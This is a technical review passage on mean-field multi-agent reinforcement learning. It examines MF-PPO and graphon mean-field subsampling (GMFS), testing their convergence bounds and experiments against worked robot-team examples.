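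The limit gives the wrong answer for the all-or-nothing reward. When agents in an infinite team flip private coins, the share is exactly one half, so the limit predicts the full reward of 1, but large finite teams earn almost nothing. The assumption that rewards vary continuously with the proportions excludes this case, because moving one of 10,000 agents changes the shares by only 0.01 percentage points but drops the reward from 1 to 0. The limit cannot represent Kuba and colleagues' game at all, because proportions do not determine its reward.

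### Mean-field policy optimisation

Before these results, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed a learning algorithm for the limit in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They considered cooperative teams with one shared reward, where transitions and rewards do not depend on the agents' names. They showed that such a team has an optimal policy that treats the agents alike, then restricted the search to policies in which every agent applies the same rule to its own situation and acts separately. For a finite team, their result does not justify this restriction, because an optimal policy that treats agents alike may need the common coin.

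In their version of the limit, the state consists of one agent's local state and the distribution of all the others. An action is a rule that assigns an individual action to every local state. The definition doesn't make clear whether the agents share one randomly drawn rule or each draw their own. If they share one, all robots at Rich must do the same thing, so a team that starts there can never divide between the sites. Its best option is to stay, which is worth 20 per robot instead of 25.5.

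The algorithm, MF-PPO, is an actor-critic method. The actor's update multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the critic's value,

$$
\pi_{k+1}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a)\, e^{Q_k(a)/\upsilon},
$$

where $\upsilon$ controls the size of the step. If two actions are equally likely and have values of 1 and 0, then with $\upsilon = 1$ the better one rises to 73 per cent. The algorithm fits a neural network to the new probabilities and repeats the process.

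Like Liu and colleagues' critic, both networks ignore the order of the agents. They use the Deep Sets design, in which one small network processes each of the other agents separately and a second network receives only the average of the results.

Li and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds the best policy so far is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum of the limit problem. A larger team helps because each additional agent provides another sample of the distribution that the networks evaluate. Halving this bound takes 4 times as many rounds, and the theorem then requires 64 times as many agents and an actor network 4,096 times as wide. The critic must also be able to represent the value of every policy that the actor can produce. The theorem covers only the limit problem and does not bound the loss when a finite team executes the resulting policy.

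In Li and colleagues' experiments on cooperative navigation with 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents, versions with the Deep Sets critic learned faster or scored higher than versions with an ordinary critic, a graph network or a critic that uses the other agents' average action. All critics had about the same number of weights, and Li and colleagues trained each version five times. However, the actor was always an ordinary network, and for 15 or more agents they replaced PPO with MADDPG because it learned faster. The results therefore support the order-independent critic, as Liu and colleagues' results had done, but do not test the convergence theorem.

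### When some agents matter more than others

Team-wide proportions describe an agent's surroundings only if all other agents affect it equally. In traffic, nearby vehicles have the most effect. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) represents these differences in influence with a graphon, a function $W(x,y)$ that gives the strength of interaction between agents at positions $x$ and $y$. For traffic, $W$ could decline exponentially with distance. Differences between agents, such as vehicle type, go into the local state.

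Each agent then has its own weighted distribution of the others' local states. Suppose a robot's three teammates have interaction strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If only the first teammate is at Rich, half of the robot's weighted neighbourhood is there, although only a third of its teammates are.

Calculating this distribution exactly would require the states of all $n$ agents. In Anand and colleagues' method, GMFS, each agent instead estimates it at every step from a sample of $\kappa$ teammates, drawn with replacement and with probabilities equal to their weights. The estimated share in any local state has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{\kappa})$, the same formula as for the coins, so with 25 draws the standard deviation is at most 10 percentage points.

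Training uses a simulated team of only $\kappa + 1$ agents. The algorithm builds a table with one value for each combination of an agent's local state, its action, and the proportions of sampled neighbours in each state and taking each action. The data it needs grows roughly like $\kappa^{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}$ and does not depend on $n$. It needs a simulator that it can start in any situation.

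Anand and colleagues assume finitely many local states and actions, and rewards and transition probabilities that change at most in proportion to changes in the neighbourhood. This excludes the all-or-nothing reward. With probability at least $1 - 1/(100e^{\kappa})$, the value under the policy learned from samples is below the value under their reference policy, which uses the full neighbourhood, by at most

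$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} \Big( \frac{H}{4} + H^2 L_P\, r_{\max} \sqrt{2 C_\kappa} \Big), \qquad C_\kappa = |\mathcal{A}| \ln\big(20 H^2 \kappa\, |\mathcal{A}|\, r_{\max}\big) + |\mathcal{S}| \ln 2.
$$

Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $L_P \geq 1$ measures how strongly the neighbourhood affects an agent's movements. Apart from a logarithm, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, so halving it takes about four times as many neighbours. Anand and colleagues point out that a sample size proportional to $\log n$ keeps the data requirement very low. But the error then shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so halving it means raising the team size to the fourth power.

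The reference policy may be poor. The learning equation scores an action by the agent's own future rewards and assumes that its neighbours take whichever actions suit it best. Anand and colleagues note that the resulting values are upper bounds, because no agent controls its neighbours. In the large two-site team, each robot would choose Rich and expect the others to leave for Poor, so all of them would end up at Rich and earn 2 per step, while the best division earns 2.61. This team satisfies all the assumptions, with equal interaction strengths. The bound on the loss from sampling therefore does not limit the distance from the team optimum.

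The only test is a simulation of 25 warehouse robots on a 5 × 5 grid, each of which can be idle, in transit or working. A working robot is worth 20 if none of its neighbours is working and only 8 if at least 12 per cent of them are, and the chance of starting work also falls with congestion. Each robot interacts equally with all others within a radius of 0.3 in a square with sides of length 1. Anand and colleagues trained policies with samples of 1 to 24 neighbours and ran each policy 30 times. The average return rose with the sample size and was close to its final level with about eight neighbours.

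That final level is the method's own result with 24 draws, so the test does not measure how far the robots were from the team optimum. If the grid is evenly spaced across the square, a robot has at most eight others within its radius, so eight draws are not a small sample of its neighbourhood. The reward also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because it falls by 12 between 0 and 12 per cent and the assumption allows a fall of at most 4.8. Even if the assumption held, the bound for 24 neighbours would be about 16,500, while no robot's return can exceed 400. The bound drops below 400 only at about 60,000 neighbours.
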